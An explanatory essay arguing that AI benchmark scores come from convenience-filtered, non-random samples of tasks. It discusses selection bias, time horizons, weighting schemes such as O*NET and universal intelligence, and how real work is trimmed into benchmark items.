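# AI Benchmarks as a Non-Random Sample of Tasks

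## What a benchmark score is and what it samples

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), compares benchmarks to standardized tests and recalls how influential they have been. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals at classifying pictures in the ImageNet benchmark, which set off the deep-learning boom. Companies now quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and several provisions of the European Union's AI Act involve benchmarks, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*.

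Few benchmarks are random samples of the work people want done. Their tasks are mostly easy to check, digital, short and cheap to grade. Plenty of useful work has none of these properties, so it matters whether a benchmark score predicts performance on untested tasks. This is a sampling question, and survey statisticians developed most of the vocabulary for it long before language models existed.

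### Items, scoring rules and scores

Each task or question in a benchmark is called an item. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and an invented example shows roughly what its items are like: a baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars a loaf; how much money does she take? GSM8K is scored by exact match, which means a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Here 63 scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even if the working is sound. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K to distinguish the task (answering short word problems) and the metric (exact match) from the phenomenon of interest, which is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can inspect the task and the metric, while the phenomenon is what readers hope the score measures.

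An item in a coding benchmark can be much larger. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at the research group Epoch AI, described one such benchmark, MirrorCode, on the group's podcast in 2026. The model receives the documentation of an existing command-line program and a copy that it can run but whose source code it cannot read. It then has to write a program that produces exactly the same string as the original on a given input. In one item, the original is a converter for the text format Markdown, with about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI help would need multiple weeks for it, though he calls this estimate extremely speculative.

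Working out the baker's takings takes a minute and building the converter takes weeks, but a program can mark both right or wrong. Such items are called verifiable tasks. Other tasks are slower and more expensive to mark. Carro and colleagues point out that when the criteria have no mathematical definition and the dataset has no answer key, a human or machine evaluator must judge the output.

The aggregate score is usually the mean of the item scores. A plain mean treats every item as equally important, whether or not anyone deliberately chose that weighting. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 repair jobs from twelve open-source projects. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports that 231 of them come from Django, a framework for building websites, 75 from the algebra package SymPy, and one from Flask, another web framework. Django jobs therefore carry nearly half the weight in any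 model's score.

### More of the same, or something else

People draw two different inferences from a benchmark score. One is about how the model would do on more items of the same kind, and ordinary statistics handles it well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating the items as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. If each of n items is scored one or zero and the mean is s, the standard error of the mean is √(s(1 − s)/n). A model that gets 70 percent on 500 items has a standard error of about 2 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 66 to 74 percent.

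The confidence interval has to be wider when groups of items are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and results on questions about the same passage tend to rise and fall together. Allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error in Miller's data. By the same reasoning, 231 Django tasks probably carry less information than 231 unrelated ones. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed. Such calculations can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for them, re-analyses one public comparison of models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

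The other inference is from the items to other kinds of task, and the error bars don't help with it. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards institute in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions. Miller's formula doesn't apply to other kinds of question, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't change that.

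An opinion poll illustrates the difference. Suppose a pollster calls 1,000 people who answer landlines and finds that 60 percent favour some law. The textbook margin of error, three points, describes how far the result might move if the pollster called a different 1,000 people who answer landlines. If only 30 percent of adults answer a landline, and support among the rest is 40 percent, then support among all adults is 46 percent, fourteen points below the poll's result. Calling another 100,000 landlines would shrink the margin of error, but the poll would still overstate support by about fourteen points.

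Pollsters would call all adults the target population. For a benchmark, it is the full set of tasks, with weights, that someone wants the score to describe, such as all software repair or all the occupational tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. The sampling frame is the list from which the tasks are drawn, such as the landline directory in the poll or the twelve code repositories in the benchmark. Coverage is the share of the target population's task types that have any items in the benchmark. Selection bias is the error that arises when a task's chance of inclusion is related to how well the model does on it, as owning a landline was related to opinion about the law. External validity is whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it. It differs from construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named after. Bean, Hafner and colleagues,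 in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, illustrate construct validity with people who race each other at sudoku to find out who is smarter.

Sampling frames often shrink for practical reasons. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) used WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites, but hosted only two of its sites. That left 367 tasks, from which it took a consecutive run in file order. The paper states that a subset chosen this way does not support generalization to the whole of WebArena, let alone to the web. *SQBench* (2026), a set of 220 workplace tasks, likewise states that it is not a statistically representative sample of occupations or organizational processes. Such caveats tend to appear in a limitations section and to be left out when the score is cited elsewhere.

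### Time horizon

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are not on the same scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offered a more intuitive unit, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula in a METR technical note (2026) gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance falls. When t = h, the chance is one half.

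A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of about 50 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. By November, public models' abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

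Time horizon is a score on a sample of tasks, although it can look like a statement about work in general because all work takes time. METR's established task suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, designed to be self-contained and scorable by a program. METR calculates the error bars by resampling that same suite. It draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, refits the curve, and repeats. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

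That interval is wide, but a model's horizon in another domain can still fall far outside it. In a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), one of its main authors reports that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where a model operates software by looking at the screen. A horizon 40 times shorter than 4 hours 49 minutes is about seven minutes.

### The argument against extrapolating

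Before today's language models existed, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* to the habit of presenting a few datasets as measures of "general" ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. After visiting the Carrot Room and others, he finds a door labelled "Everything Else", which opens onto the street.

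One case that Raji and colleagues discussed was GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks that its makers offered as a test of general language understanding. The makers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, rejected most of them because of licensing, complex formats or too little room for improvement, and ended with eight or nine tasks. Raji and colleagues called such collections "samples of convenience". In an earlier version of their paper, written for a 2020 workshop, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that showing a system can generalize from some tasks to a few others does not show that it can generalize to every language task.

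Their conclusion was more radical than a complaint about sampling. They held that no dataset could be general, so that adding rooms to the museum would be pointless. A more modest argument grants that one could define a population of tasks and sample it properly, and objects only to the samples we have:

1. Benchmark builders choose tasks largely for convenience, favouring those that are easy to check, digital, short and cheap to grade.
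2. Convenience is related to performance: models do systematically better, or systematically worse, on convenient tasks than on the rest.
3. If a task's chance of inclusion is related to performance, then results on the included tasks do not by themselves support claims about the types left out.
4. So benchmark scores do not by themselves license claims about how well models do on unmeasured types of task.

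Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and either might hold for some benchmarks and fail for others. Premise 3 is a statistical point, the same one the landline poll illustrates.

The evidence for premise 1 is good but imperfect. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3 percent took their items only from readily available datasets, and another 27.0 percent did so in part. Only 7.0 percent relied on random sampling alone. However, 55.2 percent used at least some targeted sampling, in which the builders define a space of tasks and deliberately choose items from it. But that space can itself be limited to tasks that were convenient to include. Most of the benchmarks (81.3 percent) used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024, so it misses the more elaborate tests built since.

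Premise 2 is harder to establish, because testing it directly requires scores on the tasks that benchmark builders avoid. One plausible mechanism is that developers now train models extensively by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade, rewarding the model when its answer passes. As METR observes in its note, any task that a benchmark builder can grade automatically can also be used for training, so the property that qualifies a task for a benchmark also makes models better at it. METR also notes that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that current models fail but might manage within a year or two. Choosing hard tasks in this way could instead make scores understate a model's ability. Premise 2 requires only a systematic relation in either direction, but correcting a score requires knowing which direction it is.

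METR's November 2026 update provides some early direct evidence, because it included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review, reports the results of two. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks, both from the narrow field of AI research, are a weak basis for a general claim.

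### Why a narrow sample might still be informative

The conclusion includes the words "by themselves" because a badly skewed sample could still be useful if other assumptions hold. If people who answer landlines changed their minds in step with everyone else, the pollster would misjudge the level of support but still detect the change in it. The corresponding hope for AI is that abilities are shared across tasks, so that a model that does well on benchmarks also does well on many other tasks. Statisticians would look for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores.

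Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, defended a cautious form of this view on the podcast with Adamczewski. He said one can safely infer from a high score on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, that the model can answer other self-contained questions of that sort. He added that lately it has not been much of a mistake to infer a little more than a benchmark strictly tests, since coding agents are useful for many jobs that do not obviously resemble benchmark items. Adamczewski was less comfortable with this. If he had been told in 2020 that models would reach 50 percent on GPQA, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than followed. He also doubted that anyone can say how similar a task must be to count as similar.

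METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. It found that time horizons grew exponentially at broadly similar rates across domains, but their lengths differed by orders of magnitude. This suggests that a software score is a better guide to the direction and pace of progress in other domains than to what a model can do there today. However, the nine benchmarks had to have public scores for many models and some estimate of human working time, so they were selected by much the same criteria as the software tasks.

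Burnham conceded that it is unclear how much of models' apparent generality comes from shared ability and how much from companies adding ever more kinds of task to the training data. If most of it comes from the added training data, performance on an untested type of task depends on whether the developer happened to train on something similar, and a benchmark score is poor evidence of that. Burnham suggested keeping two unrelated benchmarks hidden, one of dull office work and one of video games, and checking whether models improve on both at once. He admitted that a laboratory might still have bought a training environment that closely resembles one of them.

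## Which population of tasks a score is meant to describe

A benchmark can be biased only relative to a target population. A set of Python exercises may be a fair sample of Python exercises in general, but it is a skewed sample of office work. The exercises themselves don't determine which of these populations the score should describe.

### The quantity to be estimated

Give every task t in the target population a weight w(t), so that the weights add up to 1, and write p(t) for the model's chance of succeeding at the task. The quantity that a score should estimate is then

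Σ w(t) × p(t), summed over every task t in the population.

A model's chance of success on each task is a fact about the model, once someone has defined success and decided which tools the model may use. The weight given to each task depends on what the person asking wants to know.

Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of coding tasks, 60 percent of office writing tasks and 20 percent of physical tasks. A benchmark made up of 70 percent coding, 20 percent writing and 10 percent physical tasks gives it a score of 63 + 12 + 2 = 77 percent. An economist studying a whole labour market might prefer weights of 8, 42 and 50 percent, which give a score of about 42 percent. For the economist, the benchmark overstates the model's ability by about 35 points. For a software company whose staff spend 95 percent of their time coding and the rest writing, the score would be 88.5 percent, so the benchmark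 understates the model's ability. The three scores use the same success rates and differ only in how they weight each type of task.

The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. A rival model with success rates of 80, 75 and 20 percent loses on the benchmark, 73 to 77, but wins with the economist's weights, 48 to 42.

### Every problem a computer could pose

The broadest candidate is the population of all well-defined problems. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then formalized this definition mathematically. An environment is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions, such as a game of chess or guessing coin tosses. Their population includes every environment that a computer program can describe, provided the total reward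 never exceeds 1.

There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ.

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. This has the same form as the formula above, with 2^(−K) as the weight and expected reward in place of the chance of success. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it played superbly but could do nothing else, and chess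 is one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Nobody can compute K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The weights also fall off very fast. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex. Some concentration of this kind is unavoidable, because any weights with a finite total over an infinite set must put nearly all of that total on a finite part of the set.

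A more damaging problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in (technically, the reference machine). Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large it can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They constructed weights that strongly favour an environment in which an agent never receives reward again once it departs from some arbitrary policy. With a suitable machine, they could bring any computable policy close to the highest possible score, and bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that ranks first by Legg and Hutter's definition, close to the lowest. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

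One can reasonably object that nobody would choose these contrived machines, but excluding them on principle requires a criterion for what counts as a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of one.

### Human cognitive abilities

Another option is to take the population of tasks from psychology. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human mental abilities in three levels: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists developed it through a century of factor analysis, which looks for groups of test scores that rise and fall together.

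*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10 percent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things.

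These weights do not come from the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme "one of many possible configurations". If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning each counted for 25 percent, GPT-5 would score 90 percent instead of 57.

The list of abilities is a choice too. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) bases its generality score on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, so a model without any such ability could score at most 50 percent.

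Legg and Hutter objected to using human tests on machines. Such tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a bundle of separate algorithms, each written for one type of question. That assumption is safe for people, whose scores on number puzzles help predict much else they can do. But a machine might get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions and to use similar but different ones. This guards against memorized answers better than it guards against skills that are real but narrow.

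*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a plain mean of ability scores, because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 percent overall and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The same objection applies to any weighted sum of successes, which makes sense only when failure at one task doesn't ruin the others.

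They also say that their definition concerns human-level AI, "not economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. A score meant to predict automation would need to describe a population of jobs.

### Paid work

For paid work, the usual choice is the O*NET database. It lists 1,016 occupational titles and has detailed data for 923 of them. Each occupation has a list of task statements. One statement for tax preparers is "compute taxes owed or overpaid, using adding machines or personal computers", which *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) used to generate an exam for language models. The August 2026 release contains 18,838 statements. O*NET links them to 2,087 detailed work activities, which recur across occupations. It groups these into 332 intermediate activities, and groups the intermediate activities into 41 general ones.

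O*NET's *Task Ratings* explains that task statements are rated for importance, relevance and frequency. The ratings come mostly from workers, whom the survey reaches by sampling workplaces. According to *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), the programme uses occupation experts when workers are hard to find or employment data do not exist, as with many new occupations. None of the three ratings measures the hours spent on a task, and a daily task may take five minutes or most of the afternoon.

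The ratings compare tasks within an occupation and do not show how many people do the job. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines O*NET with employment and salary figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It weights occupations by number of workers and, separately, by number of workers times median salary. For skills, it also multiplies these weights by importance ratings. Computer and mathematical occupations, which dominate the benchmarks in the study, make up 7.6 percent of US employment, close to the 8 percent for coding in the economist's weights above.

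Weighting tasks by employment can give a quite different score from weighting them by wages. Suppose an economy consists of a million care workers earning $30,000 a year and 200,000 managers earning $150,000. Care work then accounts for 83 percent of the jobs but half of the wage bill. A model that succeeds at 10 percent of care tasks and 60 percent of management tasks would score 18 percent with employment weights and 35 percent with wage weights. Employment weights suit a question about how many people's work might change, and wage weights suit one about how much payroll is at stake, but neither measures how much the work matters to the people who receive it.

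### What O*NET leaves out

O*NET covers tasks "for which workers receive compensation", as del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler put it. It therefore excludes cooking for one's family, looking after a parent and filling in one's own tax return, although other people are paid to do all of these. Records of what people ask AI systems to do would include some unpaid work, but they miss tasks that nobody thinks to ask an AI to do.

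New tasks enter O*NET slowly. A task such as checking an AI agent's work can appear only after people have started doing it and somebody has noticed. Workers who answer the survey can write in tasks missing from their occupation's list, and the August 2026 release has 338 "emerging tasks", which are new or revised statements proposed for future data collection. New technology sometimes prompts a special effort, as when an O*NET release identified drone-related tasks for 55 occupations. But according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August update added fresh data from workers and experts for only 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data. As of September 2026, O*NET had not yet added remote work and digital collaboration to its description of working conditions.

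AI also changes the weights of existing tasks. If a model takes over a kind of work so completely that nobody is paid to do it any more, that work drops out of a population weighted by human employment. The model's score then falls, although the model is as good as before.

The hardest thing to recover from a list of tasks is how they fit together in a job. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) observe in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that compiling a table of numbers from a set of reports can be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. The table may look the same in both cases, but the work has to meet different standards. Writing a grant evaluation from a prepared dossier also differs from writing one after searching an entire archive, because someone has already selected the evidence in the dossier. Workers usually pass what they produce to a colleague who has to be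 able to use it, and a reviewer who must verify a figure has little use for a correct one without a source.

These connections also affect the arithmetic. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each one. The weighted average is 90 percent, but if every step must succeed and failures are independent, the chance of finishing the job is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Real jobs are often more forgiving because people notice and correct mistakes, but a list of tasks with ratings doesn't show where that happens.

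### How many tasks are there?

Weighting each task requires counting tasks, and there is no natural unit for doing so. The 1991 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* had over 12,000 titles, according to the National Academies, while its successor, O*NET, has about a thousand. The number of task statements also depends partly on an administrative rule, so it can change even when the work does not. Release 29.0 raised the minimum relevance rating for keeping a task on an occupation's list from 10 percent to 25 percent. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* reports that this affected 466 statements in 228 occupations beyond those that were due for an update anyway.

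Hua and colleagues instead grouped statements into 18 broad activities. Of the 12,464 statements they classified, 1,732 fall under analysis and 30 under rule enforcement. Analysis therefore gets about 58 times the weight of rule enforcement if every statement counts equally, but the same weight if every activity counts equally. Hua and colleagues warn that their counts have no labour-market weighting, so neither ratio estimates how much of each activity people do.

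Such a count can easily mislead, as an invented job with three tasks shows. A model succeeds 90 percent of the time at writing code, 60 percent at answering email and 20 percent at installing hardware, for a plain average of 57 percent. If a more careful analyst splits writing code into five tasks (writing functions, writing tests, fixing bugs, reviewing changes and writing documentation), and the model succeeds 90 percent of the time at each, the average over the seven tasks is 76 percent. With 500 coding tasks instead of five, it would be almost 90 percent.

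Weighting tasks by something that adds up, such as hours or wages, partly solves this problem. If coding takes a third of the working week, its five parts share that third, and the average stays at 57 percent however finely one divides coding.

This fixes the weights but not the chances of success, because long tasks are usually harder than short ones. Under the time-horizon formula in METR's technical note, with a horizon of two hours and β set to 1 for simplicity, a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a day's work treated as a single eight-hour task. If the same day is split into 32 fifteen-minute tasks, the average chance of success is 89 percent. The higher figure is relevant if a person hands out each piece and checks the result, and the lower one if the model has to manage the whole day alone. So the unit of counting should match how people intend to use the model, and O*NET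 contains no information about that.

### One decision or one risk

Many of these difficulties shrink when the population is chosen for a single decision. A hospital considering a model for drafting discharge letters can use last year's letters as its population, weight them equally or by the harm a mistake would do, and ignore the rest of the economy. The result would be of little interest to anyone else, which is one reason published benchmarks are rarely built this way.

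A score meant to assess a particular risk also needs a narrow population of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI as they define it, including AI that could engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or conduct all AI research and development without human input. In assessing any one of these, most of O*NET and most of the ten cognitive abilities deserve little or no weight.

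What p(t) stands for also matters. If an attacker can try 50 times and needs to succeed only once, a model with a 5 percent chance per attempt has about a 92 percent chance overall, provided the attempts are independent. Reporting the average success rate of 5 percent would understate the risk. For a project that fails if any one of its stages fails, a high average can instead overstate the model's ability by hiding the stage at which it gets stuck.

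### Is there a neutral population?

None of the candidate populations is neutral, and there is a general reason to doubt that any could be. Legg and Hutter remarked that the result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on which problems it contains and how the testers weight them, and that culture and theoretical outlook influence both. They hoped to avoid this by relying on computation alone, but the weights in their measure depend on the choice of reference machine. Weighting all tasks equally doesn't avoid the problem either, because the result depends on how the tasks are divided up. On this view, the question of how good a model is at tasks in general has no definite answer until someone chooses the tasks and their weights.

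No basket of goods is neutral, but statisticians can still publish a price index that anyone can check, because the basket is public. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar case for the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Because the list was fixed in advance, nobody can narrow it to a model's strengths after seeing the results without declaring a revision. The paper adds that choices of weights and tests still need disclosure, even when the underlying theory is independent of AI. Stating the population makes a claim about it falsifiable, which a claim about tasks in general is not, though the population may still be a bad choice for some purposes.

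Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues report, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting of the ten puts GPT-4 ahead. But the size of the gap is 30 points with equal weights, 70 if only reasoning counts, and zero if only long-term memory counts. The choice of population therefore matters more for claims about a model's level of ability, or the amount of progress, than for a comparison in which one model is at least as good on every ability.

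Naming the population also lets readers see how much of it a test misses. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler began with the 2,058 core tasks that O*NET lists for business and finance, computing and management occupations. They then used a language model to select the tasks that could have a credible practical exam using only text and no tools, which left 149.

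## How tasks are filtered on their way into a benchmark

Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler stated the criteria for their exam tasks and counted the tasks that remained. Usually nobody keeps such a record, because someone looking for convenient tasks has no reason to list the inconvenient ones. A hypothetical piece of work shows what filtering tends to leave out.

An insurance loss adjuster handles a claim for a flooded kitchen. She visits the house and has to decide whether a pipe burst suddenly, which the policy covers, or had been dripping for months, which it doesn't. She gets quotes from two builders, disputes one of them, agrees on a sum with the owner and writes up the file. The work takes her about eight hours, spread over five weeks.

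### Six filters

To turn the claim into a benchmark item, a designer has to describe it so that a model with no knowledge of the company could attempt it. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) recommends an unambiguous objective that ideally fits into two paragraphs. Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, in which models work at a computer's command line, and sees every extra word as a chance to add an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss. A description that short would probably leave out the adjuster's knowledge that one of the builders always pads his quotes. Even official lists of tasks omit some work. *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that O*NET lacks.

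The work also has to happen on a computer, because developers can reset a software environment and run a thousand copies of it at once, which they can't do with a wet kitchen. The designer therefore replaces the visit with photographs, and whoever took them has already decided what was worth looking at. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), OpenAI's benchmark of paid work from 44 occupations, likewise includes only digital knowledge work.

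Five weeks is far too long for a test, so the designer puts both quotes in a folder and leaves out the waiting, the phone calls and the argument. Running time is a constraint even for purely digital tasks. Bercovich built a task in which the model had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. Its two-hour time limit was among the longest in the benchmark, and it was left out of the first official release because it took too long to run. Bercovich argues that developers will submit results for many models only if the benchmark doesn't cost too much to run or need complicated equipment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of valuable digital work, including GDPval, and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. High scores would therefore not imply that AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

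A question about how much an insurer should pay for a burst pipe has no answer key if the answer depends on the pipe's history or on what the owner would accept. It has one if the benchmark item states that the pipe burst suddenly and supplies a table of allowable costs. A program can then compare the model's figure with the correct one, quickly and in the same way for every model. Some technical work is hard to check this way. One of Bercovich's tasks was to train word2vec, a system that represents words as lists of numbers, so that "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" should give a result near "king". The rank of "king" among the results varied from 1 to 40 over 25 runs, and Bercovich never found a satisfactory test.

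Experienced adjusters could instead read and judge each proposed settlement. If 20 models each attempt 300 such items five times, and an adjuster needs 15 minutes per answer, grading would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's work. Each new model would add another 375 hours. Writing the tasks is expensive too. *ORQA* (2026), which presents a framework for testing occupational knowledge, notes that having experts write them costs too much to repeat across hundreds of occupations.

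Finally, other researchers need to see an item to check it or run it themselves, and a real claim file contains an address, photographs of someone's home and perhaps bank details. The designer has to either remove these, which risks losing something that mattered, or invent a claim. Researchers can't easily document how much work confidentiality keeps out of benchmarks, because benchmarks contain no record of the files that insurers never released.

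After filtering, the flooded kitchen case is reduced to a made-up policy, a table of costs and a request for a number. A model that gets the number right can do something useful, but it doesn't have to work out the adjuster's hardest question, about the pipe, because the item already gives the answer. A catalogue of benchmarks would still list the item as insurance work.

Fixing a bug in an open-source project, by contrast, passes all six filters almost unchanged. A user has usually described the bug in writing, the work happens on a computer, and many fixes take a few hours or less. The project often has its own tests, which cost little to run, and the code is already public.

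### How designers choose items

The review by Bean and colleagues gives an idea of how common such trimming is. Few benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain English. Partly real tasks, such as carrying out real people's shopping requests on a mock website, appeared in 32.3 percent of the benchmarks. Constructed tasks, such as answering questions about an invented conversation, appeared in 40.7 percent, and 28.5 percent used only constructed tasks.

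Designers also reused data from existing benchmarks in 42.6 percent of cases, so a benchmark can inherit filters that its designers never chose. Human exams bring filters too. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

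Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and their designers drew from lists that had already been through some of the filters. For one benchmark, designers took passages of informal text from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for models to rewrite in academic prose. A random sample of these passages represents the database but is weak evidence about the informal writing people do elsewhere.

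These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only papers from leading conferences and excludes benchmarks that need audio or video. Companies release many prominent benchmarks without peer review, and the proportions could differ for those.

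### The old recipe and how to relax it

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a familiar recipe for reasoning tests that includes several of these filters: the tasks are text-only, experts can do them in several hours, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts still outperform the models. The last element filters for difficulty, and it stops working once models catch up, as they had on GPQA and many similar tests by May 2026. Epoch AI advises giving up at least one of the four elements and accepting that the benchmark will take more time and money to make.

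Benchmark tasks that go beyond text can be fairly easy to build. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part was first needed. The best models scored around 40 percent, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. For longer tasks, Epoch AI proposes long runs of card games, or writing a C compiler as good as those in common use.

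When grading is hard, a benchmark can use judges from a field that already has them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' work. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with law review articles, conference papers and short-story contests. Designers can also set unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, which keeps grading easy without requiring that experts do better than AI.

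A designer can keep or drop each of the four elements, which gives 16 combinations. The old recipe is one of them, and benchmarks that drop exactly one element add four more. That still leaves out eleven, including the loss adjuster's job, which takes weeks, involves more than text and has no answer key.

### Which fields get through

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed account of which tasks pass the filters. They collected 43 benchmarks for agents, in which a model acts step by step in an environment such as a web browser, and compared the 72,342 tasks with the 1,016 occupations in O*NET. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until new batches added almost no new types of work, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then matched each task to every job family and skill that seemed relevant. On 90 randomly chosen tasks, agreement between GPT-5 and two human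 annotators was 90.9 percent for job families and 89.3 percent for skills. Some disagreements have no obvious resolution. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as computing.

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, reports that 8,622 tasks, about 84 percent of the sample, matched the computing and mathematics job family, which accounts for 7.6 percent of US employment. The family makes up a smaller share, 45 percent, of all 19,179 matches between tasks and job families, because many tasks match more than one family.

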